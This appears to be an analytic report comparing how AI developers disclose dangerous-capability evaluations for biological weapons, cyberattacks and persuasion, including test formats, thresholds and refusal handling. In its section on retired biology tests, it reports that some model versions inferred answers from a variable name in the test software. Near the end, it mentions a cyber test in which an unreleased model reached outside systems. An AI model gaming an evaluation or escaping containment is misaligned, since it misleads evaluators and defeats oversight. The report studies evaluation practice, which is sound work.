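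Counting the best result that any test achieved on each criterion, Reed and colleagues found that the companies had at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria and fully satisfied eight. No company had met the other seven. Single tests did much worse than this combined figure:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on faulty laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 (55%) |
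| Claude Opus 4 | A selection from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks (its best result) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge questions (its best results) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Google DeepMind's best-reported tests met only about a quarter of the applicable criteria, so the worst-reported test in the study can have met no more than that.

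STREAM has 28 criteria, but Reed and colleagues count 23 and do not explain the difference. Judging by the checklist, the reason may be that some criteria apply only to certain tests. Three apply only when people mark the answers and three only when software does. Another three apply if the company compares the model with people, and two if it does not. So 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 criteria apply when software marks the test and the company compares the model with human experts. The smaller totals also fit this explanation. A multiple-choice test needs neither set of marking criteria, and without a human comparison three more do not apply, which leaves the 19 that applied to Gemini's tests.

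Many of the omissions would have been easy to fix. For its virology test, Google DeepMind gave the margin of uncertainty but not the experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not the uncertainty. Reed and colleagues found published expert scores for all six of the Gemini tests and added them to the company's own chart. The original showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. With the experts included, a reader could see that it beat them on three tests and was probably about level on the other three. (On the virology test the comparison flattered the model, because the experts had answered a harder version.)

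Three gaps found in every report matter most. The first is that no company printed a sample question. Anthropic, for example, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether these tested knowledge of isolated facts or planning and reasoning. OpenAI had shown in 2024 that a company could publish a sample question with the dangerous parts removed.

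The second gap was the lack of a full account of elicitation. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the ability or because the testers did too little to draw it out. Reed and colleagues accept that some of the details could help attackers or competitors, and suggest that an outside party check these and vouch for them.

Finally, no company said clearly what results would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for each test, but it did not explain what combination of results would indicate a higher level of risk. OpenAI set its thresholds in advance but did not publish them. Reed and colleagues ask only that a company say beforehand what evidence would worry it and revise that openly as it learns more. They do not think companies need to bind themselves to numerical thresholds.

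The study covers only three reports, one type of test and a few months of 2025, as its authors acknowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a broader but less exact comparison from the same summer, covered seven companies. It rated the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's report as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed, and found that DeepSeek had disclosed nothing.

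### What the easier virology test hid

In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. For the o3 report, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59 per cent.

SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which several of the listed statements may be true and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 5 chance of finding a single right answer, but only a 1 in 31 chance of finding the right combination.

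When SecureBio tested both models in this format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier version had not shown this improvement of nine percentage points, about a quarter of o1's score. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the two models. The o3 report also used an early and slightly different set of questions, so the format may not account for all of the discrepancy.

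OpenAI's report stated that the model chose a single answer, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But the report did not explain how this easier format might affect the result, although it gave such an explanation for ProtocolQA, a test OpenAI had made harder. Anyone who used the virology scores to decide whether o3 needed stronger safeguards than o1 would have wrongly concluded that nothing had changed.

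### Nine developers in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which also graded the companies' safety frameworks, is broader than the STREAM study but much less exact. Its staff used public documents and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. They organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, and not every expert on the panel graded every area.

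The six indicators in one area, Risk Assessment, cover tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, uplift trials, outside reviews of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The grades therefore reflect how well a company tests as well as how openly it reports. The institute had to assume that the companies' own documents were truthful.

| Developer and model | What it disclosed about chemical and biological tests | Risk Assessment grade |
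|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Five kinds of test, including red-teaming by 11 experts, and a conclusion on each threshold | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Numbers of questions, experts' scores, and results from outside testers | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Types of test and a conclusion, with much of the method in a report on an earlier model | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Tests of knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and longer scientific tasks, and the risk level before and after safeguards | D+ |
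| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Scores in five subject areas, with human comparisons but no stated risk level | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details of any tests | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing | F |

Four of the nine developers thus gave the public no way to judge whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They may have run tests and kept the results private, or run none. Part of the explanation for the three Chinese companies may be that no binding national rule in China deals explicitly with severe risks from advanced models, and that Chinese companies generally respond more to regulators' signals than to voluntary pledges. The fourth developer, Mistral, is French, so this explanation does not apply to it.

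Meta's report was the fullest outside the leading three. It devoted nearly twenty pages to chemical and biological tests and compared Muse Spark with other models. Meta also disclosed that it had run its most sensitive tests on isolated computers without outside tools, so the scores are probably a lower bound.

xAI may deserve somewhat more credit than its row in the table suggests. The institute assessed Grok 4.1, from November 2025, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had come out in April. In its introduction the company promises a description of its methods as well as its results for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

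Google DeepMind has a different problem because it spreads its account over several documents, with full results in separate safety reports and summaries in model cards. The institute had to piece together the tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro partly from the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which describes the previous model. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* likewise refers readers to the previous model's card for its approach to evaluating content safety. Reusing a description is reasonable if the method has not changed, but readers have to trust that it has not. Under STREAM's single-document rule, the newer card would get no credit for details that appear only in the older report.

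All five companies that described tests reported some of their elicitation techniques as well as scores. Anthropic, Meta and xAI said they had tested versions without the usual refusals, and OpenAI gave outside researchers versions that refused less. Google DeepMind used a mode that gives the model more time to reason, and Meta said it had sampled up to ten answers per task in one set of tests. The institute recorded whether companies mentioned such techniques, not whether the descriptions were complete, so its findings cannot show that companies have closed the gap that Reed and colleagues found in 2025.

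Not every company reported on more tests than before. In 2025 the institute counted at least ten chemical and biological evaluations in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. For Opus 4.7, the institute listed five kinds. This left readers with fewer measures for tracking progress from one model to the next. However, it is sensible to drop tests that are no longer informative, and Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

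### What changed in OpenAI's report on GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, is much more informative about biological tests than the company's report on o3, published seventeen months earlier. It gives the number of questions, the source of the comparison and a numerical threshold for each of the four tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. On these points, the system card is more precise than the safety framework it applies.

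| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The virology test now uses SecureBio's recommended format, which is harder than the one used in the o3 report. Among 36 expert virologists, the average score was 22.1 per cent, and OpenAI set its threshold at roughly the level that only the top fifth of them reached. Astra scored 56 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for o3 in the same format. The 59 per cent in the o3 report came from the easier format, so comparing it with Astra's score would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had become slightly worse at virology.

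Refusals affect one of the results even more. On the 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, Astra's raw score was 63 per cent, well below the threshold of 80. But it had declined to answer, or to answer fully, 16 of the questions. OpenAI counts these as correct to estimate the most the model could do, which raises the score to 90 per cent, above the threshold. As in the invented example of the 62 per cent score, the treatment of refusals decided whether the model crossed the threshold. Readers can see this because the report gives both figures.

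SecureBio, which ran its own tests of a version of Astra before release, makes this correction differently, by leaving refused questions out of the calculation. By that method, Astra would have scored 86 per cent on the hands-on test (38 right out of the 44 it answered), lower than OpenAI's figure but still over the threshold.

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and the company decided to treat the model as having "High" biological capability. OpenAI also reported that two of those three tests may be saturated and that it might retire them. Scores on those two tests may therefore be a poor measure of how much more dangerous a new model is than the previous one.

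For its higher "Critical" threshold, which concerns help for experts in creating new threats, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction and design. In one, Astra had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect its function. OpenAI set the threshold for this test at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra's best result was 0.40. The company acknowledged that these thresholds are hard to set. It based three of the four on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

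OpenAI also explained why it was retiring two older tests. In one, the model had to find the single protein in each group of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some versions of the model inferred this from a variable name in the test's software. The other test scored the model's designs against a second computer model rather than laboratory results, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy the second model's mistakes. Publishing flaws like these is especially useful because other developers may be using similar tests.

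Of the three gaps from 2025, OpenAI has made the most progress on explaining what would change its conclusion. Readers can see how far each score is from its threshold, and the company says laboratory trials with people might still lead it to revise its "High" classification of Astra. But OpenAI does not say how many thresholds a model must pass to change category.

The other two gaps remain at least partly open. OpenAI lists the tools Astra could use in several of the design tests, but its descriptions of the four laboratory-knowledge tests do not give the prompts or the number of attempts. The biological chapter describes the questions in general terms without giving an example. OpenAI also withheld the three detailed threat scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, because they might help attackers. It showed the scenarios to "select trusted third parties", but in that passage it does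 not name those parties or include a statement from them. STREAM would require such a statement before giving credit for the withheld details.

OpenAI does not say whether STREAM influenced any of this. Its report shows that a developer can publish question counts, expert scores, thresholds and refusal rates for biological tests without revealing the questions, but it cannot show how common this has become among other companies.

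### Disclosure of uplift trials

Most companies' thresholds concern how much a model helps people develop chemical or biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial, which would measure that help, for any of the nine flagship models it reviewed. One of its experts called the omission "a big threat vector".

Companies had run uplift trials on earlier models. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6. One tested whether a model could stand in for a creative expert biologist, and in the other, people with doctorates planned a difficult virology procedure. For its successor, Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied on red-teaming, long tasks and tests of knowledge and skill. OpenAI had not reported a randomised uplift trial since GPT-5.

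The trial closest to real conditions took place in a working laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories ran it, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, coordinated it and paid part of the cost. The researchers randomly assigned novices to two groups, one that could use AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one that had only the internet. Google DeepMind cited preliminary results in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. The institute describes the design of the trial but does not give its result.

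By the time the institute reviewed Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in that trial was two releases old. A trial of an older model can still be informative, especially if people gained a lot from using it, because a newer model would probably help them at least as much. A small effect is much weaker evidence about how much a more capable successor would help.

In its Astra report, OpenAI cites "previous wet-lab uplift studies" as part of its evidence, but its overview of the biological tests does not describe them. This omission is significant because OpenAI says further studies of this kind could overturn its classification of the model.

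Reporting standards for these trials are also less developed. STREAM does not cover them, although McCaslin and colleagues offer some preliminary guidance. In one trial, described in the Claude 4 report, Anthropic measured how much its models helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues cite this trial as potentially valuable evidence, but say it is less valuable if outsiders cannot examine the method. Trials differ in who counts as a novice, what the comparison group may use and how the results are scored, so two companies could both report "no significant uplift" after testing quite different things.

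### Do the tests support the companies' conclusions?

Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised even the companies with the highest grades. One objected that they define dangerous abilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose which risks to test. The panel also noted that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its evaluations.

McCaslin and colleagues summarise earlier research that criticised how companies present their results. It found that some reports describe a model as better than the average human without saying which humans were compared. Others give results only for models with their safeguards switched on, which can make the models look less dangerous than they are.

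According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind acknowledged an "open question" about how well its evaluations reflect real-world risk, because written tests poorly capture the practical skills people learn in a laboratory. The company gave this as a reason for using laboratory trials.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on whether the company erred on the side of caution. For help to novices, the leading companies now mostly do. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model has crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4.7 anyway. OpenAI did the same with Astra, based on tests it considers less informative than they once were. If those tests exaggerate the danger, the result is some unnecessary refusals and restrictions. Google DeepMind, the exception, placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its threshold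 because the model's instructions for critical stages were not complete or detailed enough to help an attacker significantly. Outsiders have no figure against which to check that judgment.

Meta, by contrast, relied on safeguards to justify releasing Muse Spark. It said it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack without them, but judged that they reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Tests of what a model knows cannot confirm that judgment, so a reader would need equally detailed evidence about how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

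The reassuring conclusions about new kinds of weapons most need support, because a mistake there would do the most harm. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its higher threshold partly because its expert red-teamers found the model weak at novel approaches, and partly because it did worse than Mythos Preview on two biological design tasks. The second reason shows only that Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview on those tasks, so it is no stronger than Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's equivalent conclusion about Astra depends on provisional thresholds for tests that OpenAI itself says are only indirectly related to the threat. Both companies may well be right, but neither has said what combination of results would persuade it that a model had crossed this line, so an outsider cannot tell how close the decision was.

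## Simulated attacks: what developers report about cyber tests

Companies can test whether a model is able to carry out cyberattacks by letting it attack isolated computers. Testers give the model a target and use software to check whether it broke in. These tests resemble real misuse more closely than tests for biological weapons, which rely on questions and laboratory puzzles because a company cannot let a model build such a weapon. But the results depend heavily on how many tries the model had, which tools it could use and how strong the target's defences were.

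### Four kinds of test

The simplest kind of cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the model must break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Cybench, a public set that Anthropic and xAI both use, has 40 of these puzzles, taken from four competitions for human hackers. A high score shows that a model has many of the individual skills an attacker needs, but it is weak evidence that the model could find its way around an unfamiliar company's network, because each puzzle is designed to be solvable.

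Other tests ask the model to reproduce known flaws in real software. CyberGym, the largest in common use, has 1,507 tasks, each with a short description of a flaw that someone has already found. The description spares the model much of the search. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic point out that a model may also remember the published solution.

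A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must plan an attack and link many steps together. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Ranges come closest to a whole attack, but real networks are actively defended. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. OpenAI's ranges include at least one scenario that temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many defences at once.

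Testers can also ask the model to find unreported flaws in real, widely used software. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported, so finding one is strong evidence of ability. But such a test is hard to repeat, because the software's developers fix the flaws and the result depends on which programs the testers chose, how much computing they paid for and how they judged the severity of the flaws.

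### Why the number of attempts matters

If a model succeeds in 20 per cent of single tries at a task, the chance that it fails twelve independent tries in a row is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, so it succeeds at least once about 93 per cent of the time. A company could truthfully report either 20 per cent, which specialists call "pass@1", or 93 per cent, which they call "pass@12".

Pass@12 matters more for a criminal who can try thousands of targets and needs only an occasional success, while a spy inside a closely watched network may get only one chance. OpenAI similarly says in its report on GPT-5.5 that consistency affects both the cost of an attack and whether the model could evade defences that look for repeated attempts.

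OpenAI measured success in three ways in that report. On professional-level puzzles, it ran the model 16 times and reported how often it succeeded within twelve tries. On CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, it reported the single-try success rate over three runs. On its 15 simulated networks, the model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. Under this last rule, a model with a 5 per cent chance of success in each trial would pass 56 per cent of the time.

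GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios. OpenAI lists each scenario only as a pass or a fail, so a reader cannot tell whether the model succeeded once or every time. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex passed, the later GPT-5.4 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed. These differences could be mostly luck.

The choice of scoring rule can hide much of a model's improvement. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI on CyScenarioBench, its set of long attack tasks. The number of challenges solved at least once rose modestly, from five of eleven for GPT-5.4 to seven for GPT-5.5, while the average success rate per try nearly tripled, from 9 to 26 per cent.

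Readers can't reliably convert between success rates for single tries and for several tries, because the formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. On UK AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7 per cent of single tries. If that rate applied to every task, the model would succeed at least once in five tries 99.6 per cent of the time. The institute measured 90.5 per cent, give or take 13 points. Chance could explain some of the gap, but the model probably failed a few tasks almost every time. Companies therefore need to publish both rates.

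Results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) the model can use per attempt. UK AISI capped GPT-5.5 at 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and performance was still improving at the cap, so a failure shows only what the model could not do within that limit. Reports also differ on how often GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range. OpenAI reported one of ten attempts, while Digital Watch gives UK AISI's figure as two of ten.

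### Five reports compared

The information in the table comes from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index and, for GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's own report. "None listed" means the institute's entry on cyber tests contains no information, though the company's full report might.

| Developer and model | Tests | Attempts per task | Tools and model version | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
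| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Puzzles, CVE-Bench, simulated networks, real software, three outside testers | 16, 3 and 16; none given for real software | Linux computer with security tools; launch version, plus one with fewer refusals | Earlier GPT models | "High", below "Critical" |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Puzzles, known flaws, Firefox flaws, UK AISI's simulated network | 10, 1 and 5; none listed for the network | A tool for reasoning between steps; version not listed | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | No threshold applies; "roughly similar" to Opus 4.6 |
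| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two sets of attack challenges, outside testers | None listed | Command line, Python and web search; with and without Deep Think mode | Other Gemini models | Above the alert threshold, below the first critical level |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Knowledge, puzzles, realistic challenges, social engineering | None listed | Linux computer with command line and Python; three versions | Other models | "Moderate" risk |
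| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Knowledge questions and Cybench | None listed | None listed | Other models and human experts | None stated |

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how the tests led to a decision. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 attack simulations, but OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a model to attack well-protected targets in the real world. In an open-ended test on such targets, GPT-5.5 did not produce a complete working attack, and OpenAI cited this as evidence against a "Critical" rating. Readers can see which result informed the decision, even if they think the threshold is too high.

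According to Google DeepMind's entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on the cyber tests in Deep Think mode, which gives it more time to reason. If the company had tested only that mode, it would have underestimated the model's cyber abilities. Deep Think is the only mode the institute lists for the chemical and biological tests.

Even careful readers can easily lose track of how many attempts a score reflects. The institute describes the Cybench result for Opus 4.7 as success within ten tries in one place and as the single-try rate measured over ten trials in another. The model scored 96 per cent, so the difference mattered little here, but it could have been large on a harder test.

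Comparing companies is also difficult when they label the same test differently. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies one of the benchmarks in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro as Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the companies' scores were comparable. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark scored zero, while GPT-5.5 scored 26 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 29 per cent. Someone reading only the companies' reports, which are otherwise hard to compare, could easily have missed this large gap.

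### When models outgrow the tests

Mythos Preview solved every Cybench puzzle that Anthropic gave it, in all ten tries. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the strongest models and said it might stop reporting such puzzles. OpenAI did not run its professional-level puzzles on GPT-5.5 Pro because the standard GPT-5.5 had already saturated them.

Both companies moved towards open-ended work on real software, which is a better test but harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's version, VulnLMP, let GPT-5.5 search widely used programs for security flaws for days at a time. To accept a flaw as dangerous, OpenAI required reproducible evidence that separate software had verified, so a crash alone was not enough. The model found credible leads but did not turn them into a complete attack. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads to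 pursue.

The strict standard of proof would make a positive result convincing, but the result was negative, and how reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was. OpenAI does not give the number of programs, the number of runs or the computing budget. Naming the programs might help attackers find unfixed flaws, but giving the number of runs seems unlikely to help them.

### Claude Mythos Preview: what outsiders could confirm

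Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Citing the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected partners, who would use the model to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's voluntary framework has no cyber threshold, so the company based the case for one of its most consequential release decisions on the tests and its interpretation of them.

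Carlini and colleagues published a good deal about those tests, including the set-up, explanations of several software flaws that developers had since fixed, and a comparison of Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 built a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built one 181 times.

In the model's system card, Anthropic added that the test left out some of the browser's main defences and that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Without these details, a reader might have thought the model could break into an ordinary copy of Firefox in dozens of ways. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did far better than the older models.

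Carlini and colleagues wrote that the run which found a 27-year-old flaw in one operating system cost less than $50. They warned that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, since nobody knew which of about a thousand runs would succeed. The whole search cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The Future of Life Institute's index quotes the $50 figure without the warning.

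Anthropic withheld far more than it published, because over 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed and describing them would have put users at risk. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the withheld documents. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not altered the document since April. Until a document is released, readers cannot tell from its hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

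The claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws was mostly an extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic reasoned that, if this held for the rest, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws. However, Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the experts first, so the sample may not represent the others.

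The system card also includes results from outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name in that passage. They tested an early snapshot of the model, which failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. According to Epoch AI, the version that partners received in April completed UK AISI's industrial range in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had described the snapshot as early and the results as a lower bound, but readers could not have told from this how much stronger the released model was. Outsiders could also consult AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

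In June, Epoch AI tried to determine whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them, which public debate had conflated. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were level, partly because they had looked at results for the early snapshot and partly because they had relied on nearly saturated tests.

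Epoch AI could not confirm a comparable leap in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 262 per cent above its 2025 level in May, just after the partners got access. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software that earlier AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered than in finding more flaws.

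The two verdicts differ largely because of the tests available. Exploitation had new public benchmarks that the models had not yet saturated, so Epoch AI could compare companies on the same scale. No such test existed for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI had to rely on company testimonials and a trend that had more than one explanation. Even for exploitation, it had to read some scores off published charts and write privately to one benchmark's creators to learn how many of its tasks were solvable.

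In May, Cheng, Lucas, Carlini and other Anthropic researchers returned to the subject in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). They wrote that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had worried them most. The outside evidence supports them on that point.

### The newest reports

OpenAI also based its next major decision on open-ended tests. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Working with experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). This is close to what GPT-5.5 had failed to do, so OpenAI seems to have applied its rule consistently. Outsiders can check a positive finding more easily than a negative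 one because the software's makers can confirm the flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests that informed the "Critical" assessment from those it labels "informational". Readers can therefore see which results mattered to the decision, which most earlier reports did not state.

Anthropic has partly returned to fixed scores. Its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two of the newer benchmarks that Epoch AI used. So companies need not rely permanently on judgement when models saturate existing tests, as long as someone keeps writing harder ones.

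Evaluators may have to write new cyber tests quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the faster trend. UK AISI then built a harder range with a well-defended corporate network, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all twelve attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. These results show a difference between the two models, but they cannot show the limit of Astra's abilities because it completed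 every attempt.

### Moonshot's before-and-after scores

The Chinese companies in the July index disclosed almost nothing about cyber risk. Z.ai published a CyberGym score for GLM-5 but presented it as a measure of performance rather than danger, and Alibaba and DeepSeek published nothing. Moonshot, which the index did not cover, disclosed more when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to let anyone download the model.

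Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of how well its models exploit real software flaws. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent.

This comparison is unusually informative because it isolates the effect of a single safeguard. Anthropic also tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, but the Future of Life Institute's entry gives no score for a version without that effort. Moonshot's figures are not especially flattering, because although the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, the released model was still far more capable than its predecessor. A reader told only that Moonshot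 had curbed the model's hacking ability could easily have assumed that it was less dangerous than Kimi K3.

Readers cannot tell from the scores alone how many tasks the test contained, how many attempts the model had or what result would have stopped the release. Because the model is open, outsiders can fill some of these gaps by running their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had already done this for Kimi K3. It published a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench and a breakdown of how far the model got at each stage. Moonshot did not release the version that scored 90.5 per cent, so outsiders cannot test it, and the size of the reduction rests on Moonshot's own figures.

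## Scenarios, experiments and records of real use: political misuse

Political misuse is harder to test than cyberattacks, because software can confirm that a model broke into a computer but testers have no comparable way to confirm that a model changed how people vote. Companies also publish less about it. Yet it was the kind of misuse that most worried the experts SIPRI consulted. Boulanin and colleagues asked a small group from government, academia, civil society and industry to rate their concern about three kinds of misuse from 0 to 5. They also asked whether generative AI had introduced new threats or mainly changed existing ones.

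| Kind of misuse | Gave the highest rating | Average rating | Said generative AI had introduced new threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 14 of 15 | 4.9 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 of 15 | 4.4 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 1 of 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 11 |

With so few answers, chance could shift these shares a lot. If the experts had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be 68 to almost 100 per cent for political misuse and 32 to 84 per cent for cyberattacks, which overlap. But SIPRI and UNODA had invited them to discuss these risks, so they were not a random sample. Boulanin and colleagues also noticed that the experts' backgrounds influenced their judgements, as in the disagreement between AI researchers and biosecurity specialists over biological weapons.

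The poll's question about political misuse covered "surveillance, deception, persuasion" together, so an expert worried about secret police and one worried about fake news would have given the same answer. The poll is a good reason to ask what companies disclose about political misuse, but it does not measure how dangerous that misuse is.

### How companies classify the risk

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of its main risks, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". It dropped persuasion from the second version, in April 2025. OpenAI said the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also said many of the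 problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions.

By that definition, a manipulated election would count only if it led to mass violence or economic disaster. That limit is defensible in a framework about catastrophes, but it leaves out the harm people usually fear from election interference, that the wrong government takes power.

OpenAI also requires a tracked harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered this the only technical ground he could find in the rules for excluding persuasion. He accepted that a company can leave out harms that society can deal with after they start, but objected that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it has begun.

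OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may work well, but the change removed a promise to disclose. OpenAI promises to publish test results for every tracked category and, where feasible, to share summaries of its findings on a second list of "research categories". It moved nuclear risks to the second list, but persuasion is on neither list.

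In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that includes the risk again under the name "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm only for the framework's other three risks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's current rewrite of the Preparedness Framework followed a cyber test in which an unreleased model reached outside systems, so concerns about containment rather than persuasion prompted the rewrite.

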